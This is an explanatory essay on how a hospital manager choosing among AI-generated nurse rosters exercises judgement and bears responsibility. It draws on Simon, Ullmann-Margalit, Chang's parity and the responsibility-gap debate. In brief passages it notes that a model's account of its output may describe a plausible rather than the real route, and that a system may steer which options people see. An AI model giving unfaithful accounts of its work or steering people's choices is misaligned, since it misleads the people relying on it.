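# Human judgement and responsibility when AI can generate many acceptable options

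## What changes when the options come from a machine

Generative AI systems, such as the language models behind chatbots, can produce many versions of a plan, a design or a letter with little more effort than it takes to produce one. In *Why We Like Things*, the writer Celine Nguyen describes the result as a shift in knowledge work from production to selection. Suppose a hospital manager needs a four-week roster for a ward of thirty nurses. She gives a model the staffing rules and asks for twenty rosters. Eight break a rule. The other twelve meet every rule but differ in who works the nights. One gives most of the nights to the newest nurses. Another shares them evenly, which means refusing several requests for evenings off. A third gives many of them to two nurses who once said they didn't mind. The manager has to choose one of the twelve and post it by Friday.

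The twenty rosters are her option set, meaning all the candidate outputs in front of her. The twelve that pass every requirement she stated are the acceptable options. She is the chooser, the person who selects from the option set and uses the result.

Twelve is small compared with the number of possible rosters. If a night shift needs three of the thirty nurses, there are 4,060 ways to staff one night, and the number of ways to staff twenty-eight nights has 102 digits. Rules about rest days and consecutive shifts remove nearly all of these, but even if only one in a billion billion remained, there would be more rosters than anyone could read in a lifetime.

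Real wards can also have no roster that meets all their rules. *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (Nabeshima, Banbara and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduling program for a Japanese hospital with some 760 nurses on 19 wards, where head nurses draw up the rosters by hand. The program separates hard rules, which a roster must satisfy, from soft rules, which it should satisfy as far as possible. In 60 per cent of the test cases, which the team built to resemble the hospital's usual ones, no roster met all the hard rules and the program had to relax some. *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems* (2026) uses only roster puzzles for which a solver confirmed that exactly one roster fitted the rules, so there is nothing to choose between. The manager's position is closer to a task in *MAPLE* (2026), a paper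 on planning with language models. The task is to draw up a week's roster for 38 nurses that first provides fixed coverage, then meets fairness and personal preferences as far as possible.

### Four steps, and who takes them

A decision like the manager's has four steps: stating the requirements, generating, screening and committing.

The manager states most of the requirements, copying some from hospital policy and adding her own. The model also helps to set them, because ordinary words leave quantities open. *ASTOR* (2026) takes rostering problems in which each shift request has a number for its strength, replaces the numbers with phrases such as "slightly prefers", and has the system work out numbers again. More than one set of numbers would give the same order of preferences. A manager who writes that fairness "matters a lot" also leaves the model to work out a number, and she will probably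 never see it, if the model uses one at all.

Her list is unlikely to be complete either. At Yamanashi the team spent about a year on four-week rounds in which the program produced a roster, the head nurse of the ward marked what was unacceptable or unnatural, and the team revised the rules. Head nurses voiced much of what they knew only when they saw a roster that got it wrong, and Nabeshima and colleagues still call their list of rules "inherently incomplete". An explicit rule for spreading the workload evenly, the point on which the manager's twelve rosters differ, was added only after nurses had used the system and asked for, among other things, a better balance of night shifts.

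The model alone generates the options. Screening, which means comparing the options and discarding most of them, has two parts. A program can count the nurses on each shift and cut the twenty rosters to twelve without anyone's opinion. To get from twelve to one, the manager has to read the rosters side by side, which is slow. The Yamanashi team reports that people often underestimate the labour of reviewing a schedule. The manager could ask a model to rank the twelve, but then she would have delegated most of the screening as well.

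She commits to a roster on Friday when she posts it and the nurses begin to arrange childcare around it. Posting takes a few seconds, and a program could do it. But somebody with authority over the ward has to have decided that this roster, or whichever one the program posts, is the official one.

### What the slow way taught

People rarely begin an ordinary decision with twenty options to choose from. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, the economist Herbert Simon (1978) criticised the textbook picture in which a decision maker knows every alternative and can compute what follows from each. In practice, people have to search for alternatives with limited information and limited ability to calculate, so they form an idea of how good an option has to be and stop searching when they find one that good. Simon called this satisficing. A head nurse who draws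 up a roster by hand works in much the same way, stopping when she has one that will do, and she isn't expected to produce others.

Simon also expected people's standards to rise when good alternatives are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. If he was right, seeing how easily the twelve rosters meet the rules will lead the manager to ask for more than the rules require.

By building the roster in pencil, the head nurse also learns what it depends on. She finds out that the third weekend is covered only because one colleague agreed to a swap, and she remembers this when somebody calls in sick. The manager choosing among twelve finished grids doesn't learn this. *Earning taste and judgment*, a software engineer's essay, makes the same complaint about programming, arguing that junior developers become senior ones by working through harder and harder trade-offs, and that AI agents will now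 do that practice for them. This is a forecast drawn from one engineer's career.

The Yamanashi trial is partial evidence against this, since reviewing generated rosters brought out knowledge that the head nurses had never put into words. But their hospital makes rosters by hand, so they already had that knowledge. The trial doesn't show whether a manager who has never built a roster would learn as much from reading twelve generated ones.

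The twelve rosters also look alike. *Good Taste the Only Real Moat Left* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, says that ten AI versions of a web page or an email usually include a few weak ones, a large group of acceptable ones, and one or two that are close to right. That is an impression, not a count, but the roster example shows why a neat appearance stops being a sign of quality. Crossings-out on a hand-drawn roster show where its maker struggled, while a generated roster is the same clean grid whether or not it shares the nights fairly.

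When a machine produces the options, there is also no person to ask about them. Frank Ng, a columnist in Hong Kong's *The Standard*, writes that professional review has traditionally relied on two people, one who prepares the work and another who can ask how and why a figure came about. A model will answer such questions too, but its answer is more generated text, which may describe a plausible route to the result rather than the real one. Ng's worry applies less to the Yamanashi program, a logic solver that records broken rules and, where it can, the limit and the actual value, so a head nurse can check its account. Even so, no such record gives a reason for assigning the nights to the newest nurses, because nobody had one.

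People had to choose among many options long before AI. In *We are all now editors, curators, critics*, the technology analyst Kashyap Kompella points out that newspaper editors have always cut thousands of events a day down to perhaps a hundred stories. But an editor can call the reporter with questions about a story, which someone choosing among AI-generated options can't do.

The manager's worst difficulty on Friday is that all twelve rosters meet her requirements, so the requirements no longer help her choose. She could also require equal nights for everybody, which would rule out most of the twelve. But equal nights conflict with honouring people's requests, so she'd have to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other. An instruction in the *MAPLE* task sets this kind of trade-off by increasing the fairness penalty weight by 8 after a staff survey, and somebody had to choose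 the 8. Adding a rule moves the decision back to the first step, but she still has to make it. Or she may find no reason to favour any of the twelve and simply pick one, which is different from choosing it for a reason.

### Judgement, taste and expertise

People who discuss such decisions use three words for the ability involved, often interchangeably. They are worth keeping apart.

- **Judgement** is the ability to decide a particular case well when the rules leave it open.
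- **Taste** is the ability to tell better from worse among options where no agreed test settles the matter.
- **Expertise** is the knowledge and skill that a person has gained through practice in a field.

The manager needs expertise to know which shift patterns leave a nurse short of sleep, and judgement to weigh an equal share of night shifts against personal requests. The word "taste" sounds odd for a roster and more natural for the wording of the letter sent with it, although some writers now extend it to both.

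The blogger Philip Su (2026), in *"Taste" Will Not Save You*, complains that some people use "taste" to mean whatever current AI can't yet do, and others to mean an indefinable human quality that no machine could ever have. Under either usage, machines lack taste by definition, so no experiment could test whether they have it. If taste is instead an ability to tell better from worse, a person may lack it and a machine may turn out to have it.

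### Four things "responsible" can mean

Suppose the manager posts the roster that assigns the night shifts to the newest nurses. In the third week, one of them is worn out and gives a patient the wrong dose.

This outcome had several causes: the model generated the roster, the manager posted it, a colleague's flu left the ward short, and the nurse misread a label. Causing an outcome means making a difference to whether it happens, so even a virus can be a cause.

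Answerability is narrower. A person is answerable when others can rightly ask them for reasons. The new nurses can ask the manager why they got the night shifts, and they could have asked on the day she posted the roster, before anything went wrong. If she replies that the computer produced it, she has explained where the roster came from but not why she posted it.

A person is accountable for a decision if they can be blamed or penalised for it, or required to repair the harm it caused. The hospital might reprimand the manager, or expect her to redo the roster and give the nurses back their rest. A person can be answerable for a decision without deserving any of this. If every experienced nurse was away on compulsory training that month, the manager owes the new nurses that explanation, but they may have nothing to blame her for once she has given it.

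Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished, and it can exist without moral fault. Depending on local law, the hospital may have to compensate the patient even if the manager who chose the option acted sensibly throughout.

None of these depends on having made the work oneself. Kompella gives the example of a publisher who answers publicly for a fraudulent memoir that someone else wrote. Ng goes further and concludes that when AI prepares the work, the human reviewer is the only accountable party left, and must therefore examine the evidence and assumptions closely enough to make the conclusion their own. He may well be right about who is accountable, but the arrangement may still be unfair to a reviewer who had one afternoon to review twelve grids.

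### The claim that taste is now scarce

In 2025 and 2026, people in the technology business began saying that taste is the skill AI leaves to humans. *Have good taste?* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) collects several of these claims. Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, predicted that once everyone can make whatever they like, people will stand out by what they decide to make. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called taste "a new core skill". *Is taste the one thing AI can’t replace?* (The Star, 2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes taste in this context as the judgement of a human who guides the machine and selects from its many outputs.

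Ellison Carter makes the fullest argument for the claim, from outside the industry, in *Taste and the End of Scarcity*, an essay for Harvard's school of public health. For most of history, Carter observes, technical workers had to ask whether they could do a thing at all, and they used whatever worked. Now an engineer with a model can produce in an afternoon what used to take a team three months. Carter argues that people can exercise taste only when they have more than one viable option, so scarcity confined taste to art and fashion, and abundance now brings it into engineering. In Carter's own field, environmental health, models can generate dozens of scenarios of people's exposure to a hazard in the time it once took to set up one, so researchers now have to ask which scenario serves which community. Carter admits to being less certain about taste than about almost anything else in the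 series of essays.

Christine Lemmer-Webber (2026), in *But where does taste come from?*, agrees that taste matters but argues that people can't have it without doing the work. Famous non-practitioners, such as the record producer Rick Rubin or Steve Jobs, chose from the work of practitioners who had exceptional taste themselves, whereas someone who selects from a language model's output is choosing from "the averages". Lemmer-Webber argues that taste in a craft comes from trying things and failing at them, and that heavy use of generative tools dulls it. The essay offers one case as evidence, in which a blogger published an essay in praise of taste, readers said that it sounded machine-written, and the blogger conceded that a year of reading model output every day had probably influenced the prose.

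Carter and Lemmer-Webber both think that people acquire taste through practice, but they disagree about whether selecting counts as practice. Carter thinks it can, provided that people have to defend their selections to others who see things differently and to the communities that live with the results. Lemmer-Webber thinks that only making things counts. The AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer says, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, that if an AI can train on taste, it can learn it, which would undercut both views.

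On the ward, the popular claim means that some managers, given the same twelve rosters, would regularly choose one that turned out better for nurses and patients, and that a model asked to rank the twelve would do worse than those managers. Either part could be false. Carter and Lemmer-Webber argue from their own experience and from examples, and neither measures how well people or models choose.

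## Deciding when several options are good enough

Suppose the hospital manager reads all twelve of her acceptable rosters and finds no reason to favour one over the rest. "Picking and Choosing", a 1977 paper by the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, distinguishes the two acts in its title. By its definition, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*, a person chooses when differences in her preferences determine which option she takes. The manager is indifferent between the rosters, so if she takes one anyway, she is picking.

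Ullmann-Margalit's standard example is a shopper facing a row of Campbell's soup cans, who has a reason to take a can but no reason to take one rather than another. In the 1984/85 yearbook of the Wissenschaftskolleg, a research institute in Berlin, she used a bowl of sweets to set out the conditions: you believe the sweets are identical, you may have only one, and you would rather have one than none. If any of these conditions fails, the puzzle disappears, because you could take the best one, take several, or take none. She cites Leibniz, who thought there can be no choice between absolutely indifferent things because a choice must have a reason. People still take one of the sweets, and she calls this picking.

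The ward needs exactly one roster, and any of the twelve is better than none, so two of these conditions hold. But the manager can't regard all twelve as identical when one gives the newest nurses most of the nights and another shares them out. If two rosters differ only in that two equally experienced nurses swap a Tuesday day shift, and neither nurse minds, then the rosters are as interchangeable to her as the soup cans, and spending an hour comparing them would waste her time. The condition concerns what the picker believes, though, so a manager who has only glanced at the rosters may pick between two that she would have told apart if she had read them.

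In *The Concept of Picking*, Peter Stone (2011) asks when picking is justified. He argues that people mostly act on reasons, but sometimes their reasons fail to single out one option. Something other than a reason then has to make them take one, such as a roster being on top of the pile. Stone concludes that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification, and that they are equally desirable in the right circumstances.

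If a nurse asked the manager to justify the roster, the answer would depend on whether the manager had chosen it or picked it. If she chose it, she can name something it has and the others lack. Defending a pick means defending the claim that she had no reason left to prefer one roster over another, which is harder than it sounds because one overlooked difference would refute it.

Stone also distinguishes picking from holding a formal lottery, such as a coin toss. If a manager always takes the first roster the model lists, a pattern in the order could make the same nurses lose out every month. Drawing lots removes the effect of the order, but it won't help a nurse who does badly in most of the twelve rosters.

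### When it makes sense to stop looking

A head nurse who satisfices, in Herbert Simon's sense, has a reason to stop at her first workable roster, because drawing up another would take another evening. That doesn't show the roster is better than the ones she never drew up, and she doesn't need to believe it is.

It is rational to stop searching when the likely improvement is probably not worth the extra time and effort. The size of that improvement depends on how much the options that meet the manager's standard differ, and on whether the standard covers what she cares about. AI has made options faster to generate, but she still has to read them. She can get a thirteenth roster with no effort, but if each takes twenty minutes to read carefully, the twelve she already has will take four hours, so she could reasonably stop after three or four.

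Which roster she ends up with then depends on the order in which she read them. She can reduce this element of luck at almost no cost, because some comparisons don't need a careful reading. A spreadsheet can count each nurse's nights in all twelve rosters within seconds, and it would be hard to excuse stopping at the first acceptable roster without having done that. (How much people lose on average by stopping there is a matter for formal models.)

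### Two rosters that are neither better, worse nor equal

Satisficing doesn't help the manager choose between two rosters once she has read both properly and both meet her standard. Suppose Roster A shares the nights evenly but leaves five requests for evenings off unmet. Roster B leaves only one unmet, but gives many of the nights to the two nurses who once said they didn't mind.

The philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) argues in *Hard Choices* that a pair like this may stand in a fourth relation, distinct from "better", "worse" and "equally good". In her small-improvement argument, she compares the options in one fixed respect, which here is how good each would be as a roster for this ward.

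1. The manager compares A with B and judges that neither is better.
2. She changes A so that it grants one of the five refused requests and is otherwise the same. The new roster, A+, is better than A.
3. She compares A+ with B. One evening off doesn't settle the matter, so A+ is still not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. But A+ is better than A and not better than B, so A and B are not equally good.
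5. Therefore A is not better than B, not worse than B, and not equally good.

Step 4 follows from the principle that if two options are equal, either can replace the other in a comparison. An opponent has to attack steps 1 and 3, which are judgements. Chang mentions empirical work suggesting that people make such judgements, but this work doesn't show that they are right to make them.

The conclusion still allows that A and B are incomparable. Chang rejects this for hard choices. People facing one sometimes rationally conclude that they have most reason to take a particular option, and she doesn't see how they could if the options were incomparable. She also thinks a person can only "plump" between incomparable options, meaning select one in a way that reason doesn't govern, whereas people choose careers and places to live as rational agents. She concludes that the options are comparable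 and on a par.

Chang explains parity by asking whether the difference in value between two options favours one of them and whether it has any size.

| How A relates to B | Does the difference favour one? | Size of the difference | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | Yes, A | Above zero | Choose A |
| Equally good | No | Zero | Pick either |
| On a par | No | Above zero | Commit or drift |
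| Incomparable | There is no such difference | None | Plump for either |

A difference that has size but no direction sounds odd, because when two weights or lengths differ, one is always greater. Chang answers that values have qualities as well as quantities. For example, two student papers can both deserve a B, one because it is original but poorly developed and the other because it is well written but only repeats the lectures. They are similar in quality, but too different to be called equal.

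Parity also creates a problem for anyone comparing many options in pairs. A+ is on a par with B, and B is on a par with A, but A+ is better than A. If the manager compares her rosters two at a time and keeps whichever she likes when neither is better, she could swap A+ for B and later B for A. She would then have a roster plainly worse than one she threw away, without having made a mistake in any single comparison. This couldn't happen if, in every pair of rosters, one were better or the two were equal. She can protect herself by checking her final roster against the discarded ones.

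### Could she simply not know?

The manager may find this hard because she doesn't know enough. Chang calls this perhaps the most widely accepted explanation of hard choices, while *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2026) calls it epistemicism and counts it as a minority position among philosophers. On this view, one roster is better or the two are exactly equal, and the manager can't tell which. The explanation for her judgement in step 3 would then simply be that B was better than A all along, by more than the value of one evening off.

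She may be missing a fact. For example, one of the two willing nurses may have had a baby since saying she didn't mind nights. Or she may not know how much a refused evening counts against an extra night, and she might not find that out however many people she asks.

Chang replies that in some choices, your own judgement settles the matter. If you taste lemon sorbet and apple pie and don't find either tastier, then neither is tastier to you, and you aren't missing any information. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but you may still not prefer it to the sorbet. If the improvement is too slight to notice, you can add more cream and some cinnamon. So at least some hard choices aren't cases of ignorance.

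Chang also replies that people need only practical certainty to decide, not knowledge. Practical certainty is enough confidence for what is at stake. Someone on the way to work can be certain enough that they switched off the kitchen light, but would need far more confidence that they hadn't left an infant in the car. In the same way, people can be certain enough that neither of two options is better and that the two aren't equal. Chang grants that high stakes make such certainty harder to reach, and that people facing hard choices are usually ignorant of something, but she denies that their ignorance is what makes the choices hard.

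The sorbet example doesn't help the manager much. She has no special authority over how good a roster is for thirty other people, so her sense that neither is better could be wrong. That leaves practical certainty, and she can get some of it by phoning the nurses. If one of the two willing nurses has changed her mind, B gets worse and the choice may stop being hard, which would mean it was hard because the manager lacked information. If the calls change nothing, and granting two or three more evenings in roster A still doesn't settle the choice, an epistemicist has to say that there is an exact rate of exchange between evenings and nights that nobody knows. There could be such a rate, but it is hard to see what would make it correct.

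Wang makes a similar point using the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Even if he could predict exactly what he would contribute to the war and how much she would suffer, the choice would still be hard.

### Committing, drifting and tossing a coin

Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, accepts tossing a coin in three kinds of case. Under uncertainty, you are in effect selecting between two black boxes. If the options are incomparable, reason cannot guide the selection anyway. And if a vague concept makes it indeterminate which option you should choose, you may sharpen the concept either way. But if the options are on a par, Chang holds that it is never permissible to toss a coin on the basis of how they relate to each other. This leaves room for considerations outside that relation, such as saving time, so a manager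 with ten minutes left before a deadline may have an excuse to toss a coin.

Chang thinks the manager should commit instead. To commit, in her sense, is to put yourself behind some feature of an option, which creates a reason you didn't have before. If the manager stands behind equal sharing, she may have most reason to post roster A. A colleague who stood behind granting people's requests would have most reason to post roster B, and neither would be making a mistake.

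*Hard Choices* says only that the manager should commit or drift, though people often take it to mean that she must commit. Drifters intentionally take an option, perhaps because it is the safest or will please their parents, without standing behind anything about it. Chang considers this rational too, since it goes against none of their reasons, and remarks that "law schools are populated with drifters". But she told the student newspaper Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026) that drifting "would be a shame".

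It is hard to see why drifting is rational and tossing a coin isn't. If the manager posts roster A because it was easier to print, she has drifted. If she tosses a coin and posts roster A, she has done something Chang forbids. The nurses work the same nights either way. Wang holds that picking arbitrarily is fine in a minor case, such as whether to spend a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, but unfitting in a serious one like the student's. That seems closer to how people judge such choices, though it makes the answer depend on how serious the decision is as well as on how the options relate.

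Commitment is also easier to accept for decisions about one's own life. Most of Chang's examples are about such decisions, and she says that by committing you make yourself into a particular sort of person. A roster mainly affects other people. The manager's support for equal nights may give *her* a reason to post A, but a nurse who has lost an evening off can fairly ask why it should be a reason for anyone else. To answer, the manager would have to explain what is good about equal nights, and she had already weighed that when she found A and B on a par.

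### Handing the hard choices back

Chang objects that AI designers assume one option must always be better than, worse than or equal to another, so their systems force a ranking where there is none. She wants machines to recognise hard choices and leave them to people. In her chapter, as quoted by Wang, she writes that a machine facing such a choice should "halt its processing and await human input".

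In the interview with Cherwell, she compared the alternative to letting your parents decide everything. None of their decisions need be bad, and if the options were on a par, you could rationally have made the same ones yourself, but you would end up as their version of you. According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, an account of a talk she gave in February 2025, she accepts that a machine could predict how somebody would commit, but argues that a prediction can't replace the commitment. This follows if committing creates reasons. Someone who doubts that will see less wrong with an accurate prediction.

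Chang now leads a project to build such systems. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a recruitment tool that would flag two differently qualified candidates to the hiring committee, ask the members which values matter most, and use their answers in later decisions. The team is also prototyping an app that uses language models to take people through their own hard choices. The project lasts one year and uses simplified "toy" models, and the description gives plans but no results.

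The Tech Policy Press essay *Should we leave it to AI to make our hard choices*, which draws on her work, concludes that whether to delegate a decision depends on the structure of the choice and the values involved, not on how much is at stake. On the ward, the manager can let a program check that somebody qualified is on duty every night, which matters a great deal but has a clear answer, and decide the smaller question of evenings off herself.

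### Why an optimiser misses them

Wang agrees with Chang that current systems miss hard choices, but complains that she doesn't specify which systems she means or explain in technical terms why they fail. Wang's own argument concerns AI agents designed as optimisers, meaning systems that look for the best result given their objectives. It uses the word "incommensurable" for any two options of which neither is better and which aren't equal. (Chang uses the same word for something else, the lack of a common unit of measurement.)

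An optimiser with several objectives usually multiplies the score for each by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a program scores each of the rosters out of ten for how evenly it divides the night shifts and out of ten for how many requests it meets.

| Roster | Evenness | Requests | Total at 40:60 | Total at 50:50 | Total at 60:40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
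| A+ | 9 | 6 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 6.6 |

With equal weights, A and B tie at 7.0. A+ grants one more request and scores 7.5, so it beats B. With a single set of weights, any improvement, however small, breaks a tie. The program therefore can never reach the manager's verdict in step 3, because it will always report either that one roster is better or that the two are equal.

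Other optimisers avoid weights and return the Pareto set, which is every option that can't be improved on one objective without losing on another. Here, the set would exclude A, because A+ beats it, and include A+ and B. But it may also include a roster that nobody would find hard to reject, such as one that grants one extra request by wearing out three nurses. So two options in the set aren't necessarily incommensurable, since they may be equal or one may be clearly better.

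Wang sketches a repair in which the system applies several sets of permissible weights and declares a preference only if they all agree. In the table, 40:60 favours B over A and 60:40 favours A over B. They still disagree when A+ replaces A, so the system declares no preference, and the manager is also still undecided. If roster A granted enough requests to score 8 for them, it would win at every weighting shown and the choice would be easy.

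Wang hasn't tested whether this idea is feasible. Someone would also have to decide which weights are permissible. If only weights between 49:51 and 51:49 were allowed, one evening off would be enough to decide the choice, while with a very wide range the program would classify almost every choice as hard.

Wang admits that the argument is weaker for the manager's rosters, which came from a language model. If the manager asks a chatbot about A and B, it may well say that the choice is hard and explain why. Wang thinks that the model plays the part of a decision maker without weighing any objectives of its own, and that no study has shown language models telling incommensurable options apart from equal or uncertain ones. That may be right, but an answer that correctly lays out the trade-off between nights and evenings could still be useful to the manager, even if the model has identified nothing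 in Wang's sense.

Wang also doubts that people can always take the hard choices back. A self-driving car that returned each one to the driver would be pointless and dangerous. Some decisions do leave time for people to choose. Wang describes a study by Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers, plotted how each would affect deaths and fairness between regions, and let policy makers choose among them. A roster also leaves time for a person to decide, but if the program stopped to ask about every refused evening, the manager would soon be drawing up the roster herself.

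Another problem arises if a system learns from the rosters she posts. She may have posted roster A because she preferred it, because she picked it arbitrarily, or because she found the choice hard and talked herself into a preference. The record looks the same in each case, as Wang points out about the holiday in Lisbon. A system that treated it as evidence of preference could keep giving her rosters like A even if she had picked it arbitrarily.

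### From "acceptable" to "it doesn't matter which"

It matters which of the twelve acceptable rosters she posts, because the requirements she stated don't cover everything important. They don't specify how to divide the night shifts, and one of the acceptable rosters gives most of them to the newest nurses.

Chang calls this the covering problem. Her example, as Cheng reports, is a program that looks for applicants whose CVs resemble those of people already in the job. It can mark down good candidates because they aren't like the existing staff. Resemblance was a stand-in for what the employer wanted, and candidates can satisfy one without the other.

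Even a complete list of requirements might not be enough, because most requirements only set a minimum. Two rosters can both provide the required rest between shifts even though one provides much more. If the manager took account of everything, including differences above the minimums, A and B might still be on a par. Posting either would then be no mistake, but the choice would still matter a great deal to the two nurses who work the nights in roster B.

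The inference is sound for soup cans and for the two rosters that differ by one swapped Tuesday. It is also less safe to rely on repeatedly than once. The manager might be able to defend a monthly roster that is a little hard on the newest nurses if it is on a par with the alternatives. But if she posts one like it every month for a year, those nurses have a bad year, which no single roster shows. She would do better to compare whole years of rosters, or to rotate which nurses get the worse schedule.

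Argument can show when a manager would be justified in picking, but not how managers actually select. Ullmann-Margalit's claim that people pick constantly, and Chang's that law schools are full of drifters, are based on everyday observation, not counts. A manager who posts the first roster on the list may have satisficed, picked, drifted or run out of time. If a nurse asks why, the manager may sincerely give a reason that occurred to her later. To find out how managers select, researchers would have to shuffle the rosters, or include a worse one, and see which ones managers post.

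## Why the person who selects is held responsible

The nurses will bring their complaints about the roster to the manager, whether she chose it, picked it or drifted into it. She didn't generate it, and she may have spent less time on it than a head nurse would spend drawing one up by hand. If a worn-out new nurse then gives a patient the wrong dose, the manager may well ask why selecting a roster from a list should make her responsible for any of this.

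### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person can be blamed for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and knew, or should have known, what she was doing. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account, which requires that the person could recognise the relevant reasons and respond to them, and that the way she reached the decision was her own. Manipulation or brainwashing can excuse her because the decision is then not fully hers.

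The manager controlled what happened after the model generated the rosters. She could have edited one, asked for more, or rejected all twelve and drawn one up by hand. She had less control over which options the model gave her. *Generativism* (2026), which proposes a theory of how people learn with AI, warns that a system can steer which options feel available and so lead people to intentions that aren't fully their own. If all twelve rosters overload the newest nurses, choosing carefully among them won't help. She has to notice the problem and reject the whole set, and a fault that every roster shares is harder to notice than a difference between them.

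The person who selects a roster can know what it contains without knowing why the model produced it. Kozlovski discusses such a case, taken from Kevin Baum and colleagues. Herbert, a personnel executive, rejects April's job application on the recommendation of an accredited system. The system is biased against Black women, but it gives no reasons, and Herbert justifiably believes that it has no such bias. Baum and colleagues conclude that he isn't directly to blame for the discrimination, because he couldn't have known that he was discriminating. Kozlovski adds that he can't properly answer for it either, since he is only passing on the system's recommendation.

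The manager is better placed than Herbert because the roster shows who works the night shifts. She can see that the model gave them to the newest nurses, even if she doesn't know why. If she posts the roster without reading it, her ignorance is no excuse, because she could have read it.

Not every fault is visible in this way. A letter that cites a non-existent regulation reads just like a letter that cites a real one. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026), a study of research on generative AI in higher education, points out that teachers may tell students to verify AI answers when the students lack both the sources and the subject knowledge to do so. Someone in that position has a duty to check but can't, so they don't meet the knowledge condition.

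People's sense of their own responsibility seems to depend on the same two conditions. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight involving a drone crash, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. These feelings don't settle who is responsible, because a careless person can also feel blameless.

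### Making one option effective

A roster is only a suggestion until somebody with authority adopts it. The manager had that authority, could have rejected every roster, and put one into effect when she could see what was in it. So it is her doing that these nurses work these nights, and she is the right person to ask about it. This argument from endorsement doesn't depend on who made the roster, so it also applies to a publisher who puts out somebody else's memoir.

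A manager who posts an AI-generated roster with a shrug is responsible for it even if she barely endorsed it. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) applies Harry Frankfurt's work on the ownership of actions to AI assistants, and raises the concern that people who follow AI-generated plans will identify less with what they do. Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes the drug but wishes he didn't want it, so in one sense the action isn't his own. The manager may not identify much with the roster either, but unlike the addict, who can't easily stop, she could easily have chosen not to post it. Her shrug shows that she didn't care which roster the nurses got, and they could hold that against her. Ruth Chang's drifters, who take an option without standing behind anything about it, are answerable for the same reason.

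Justifying a choice is harder when several options are acceptable. Kozlovski imagines a meal-planning system that recommends a banana over a pear "because of its creaminess". That is a reason to eat the banana, but the pear is sweet, and the system gives no reason why creaminess should count for more. The same gap matters a great deal when a system recommends giving an organ to one patient and the doctor has to explain why the other didn't get it. The manager can show that her roster is acceptable by telling a nurse that it shares the nights evenly. But the nurse, who lost her evenings off, wants to know why even nights took priority, and the manager has to give a comparative reason or admit that she picked without one.

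The argument also holds only if the person selecting can actually reject the options. If the hospital's director has told managers to post the program's top-ranked option by noon, the manager has endorsed very little, and the nurses should take their questions to the director.

### Reasons that look ahead

There are also practical reasons to settle in advance who will answer for a roster. A manager who knows that the nurses will question her about it has a reason to count their night shifts beforehand. If the roster treats them badly, the nurses need someone who can repair the damage, and she can change the roster. Whether the hospital must also pay is a legal matter. The nurses are also owed an explanation from someone who can hear their objection and act on it in the next month's roster.

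These jobs needn't all fall to one person. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) summarises a European Commission report on autonomous vehicles that separates five gaps in responsibility an automated system may create. There may be nobody to explain a harm publicly, take the blame, or pay damages, nobody with a duty to prevent the next harm, and nobody in the habit of taking responsibility. On the ward, the manager could explain the harm, the hospital could pay damages, and the software company could fix the program.

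Holding the chooser responsible gives her an incentive to check, but this helps only if checking can reveal the fault. Threatening a manager with blame won't help her spot an error in a staff database that she can't open. And even if blaming someone is useful, that doesn't show that she deserves it. The argument from incentives supports holding responsible whoever can find and fix the fault most easily, which is often the chooser but sometimes the software company.

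In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) doubts that a right to an explanation favours human decision makers. Judges are sometimes unsure what they ought to do even when they know all the facts, and Cox argues that a judge who responds rationally to this uncertainty generally won't give an explanation that matches how she reached her decision. The manager could be in the same position if she wavered for an hour between even nights and personal requests, then wrote a memo that presented even nights as the obvious answer. Cox's argument is a reason not to treat a human explanation as a faithful record of someone's reasoning. But the nurses also want somebody who will reconsider, and the manager can do that even if her memo is imperfect, though this leaves open whether a machine could do it instead.

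### Is there a responsibility gap?

We normally hold the operator responsible for what a machine does if it works as its manual describes, but not if it explodes without warning. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that we can't assign responsibility this way for machines that learn, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can in principle predict what they will do. Society must then either stop using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the harms they cause.

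*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies the problem to war by asking who is responsible if an autonomous weapon commits what would normally be a war crime. The programmers couldn't predict the act, the commanding officer didn't choose it, and nobody can punish a machine. An army could blame the officer anyway, but Sparrow objects that officers would then sometimes be held entirely responsible for actions "over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

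Two replies to Sparrow use military rank to assign responsibility. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility beforehand for whatever an autonomous weapon does. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke would spread responsibility through the chain of command. Both proposals ensure that somebody is held responsible, but Sparrow's objection was about whether that person deserves the blame. It is less clear that a general who accepted responsibility in advance deserves blame for an atrocity that nobody could have foreseen.

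Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. As Danaher reports his argument, if we can trace the harm to a human, that person is responsible, and if we can't, nobody is a fitting target of blame and it is a mistake to demand one. Peter Königs holds that the conditions for a gap are poorly specified and its harms exaggerated. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a book chapter, argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap and that a gap need not be a problem. Tigard's argument seems right about blame, but it offers little to an injured patient, who may accept that nobody is to blame and still want compensation and an assurance that the same harm won't happen again.

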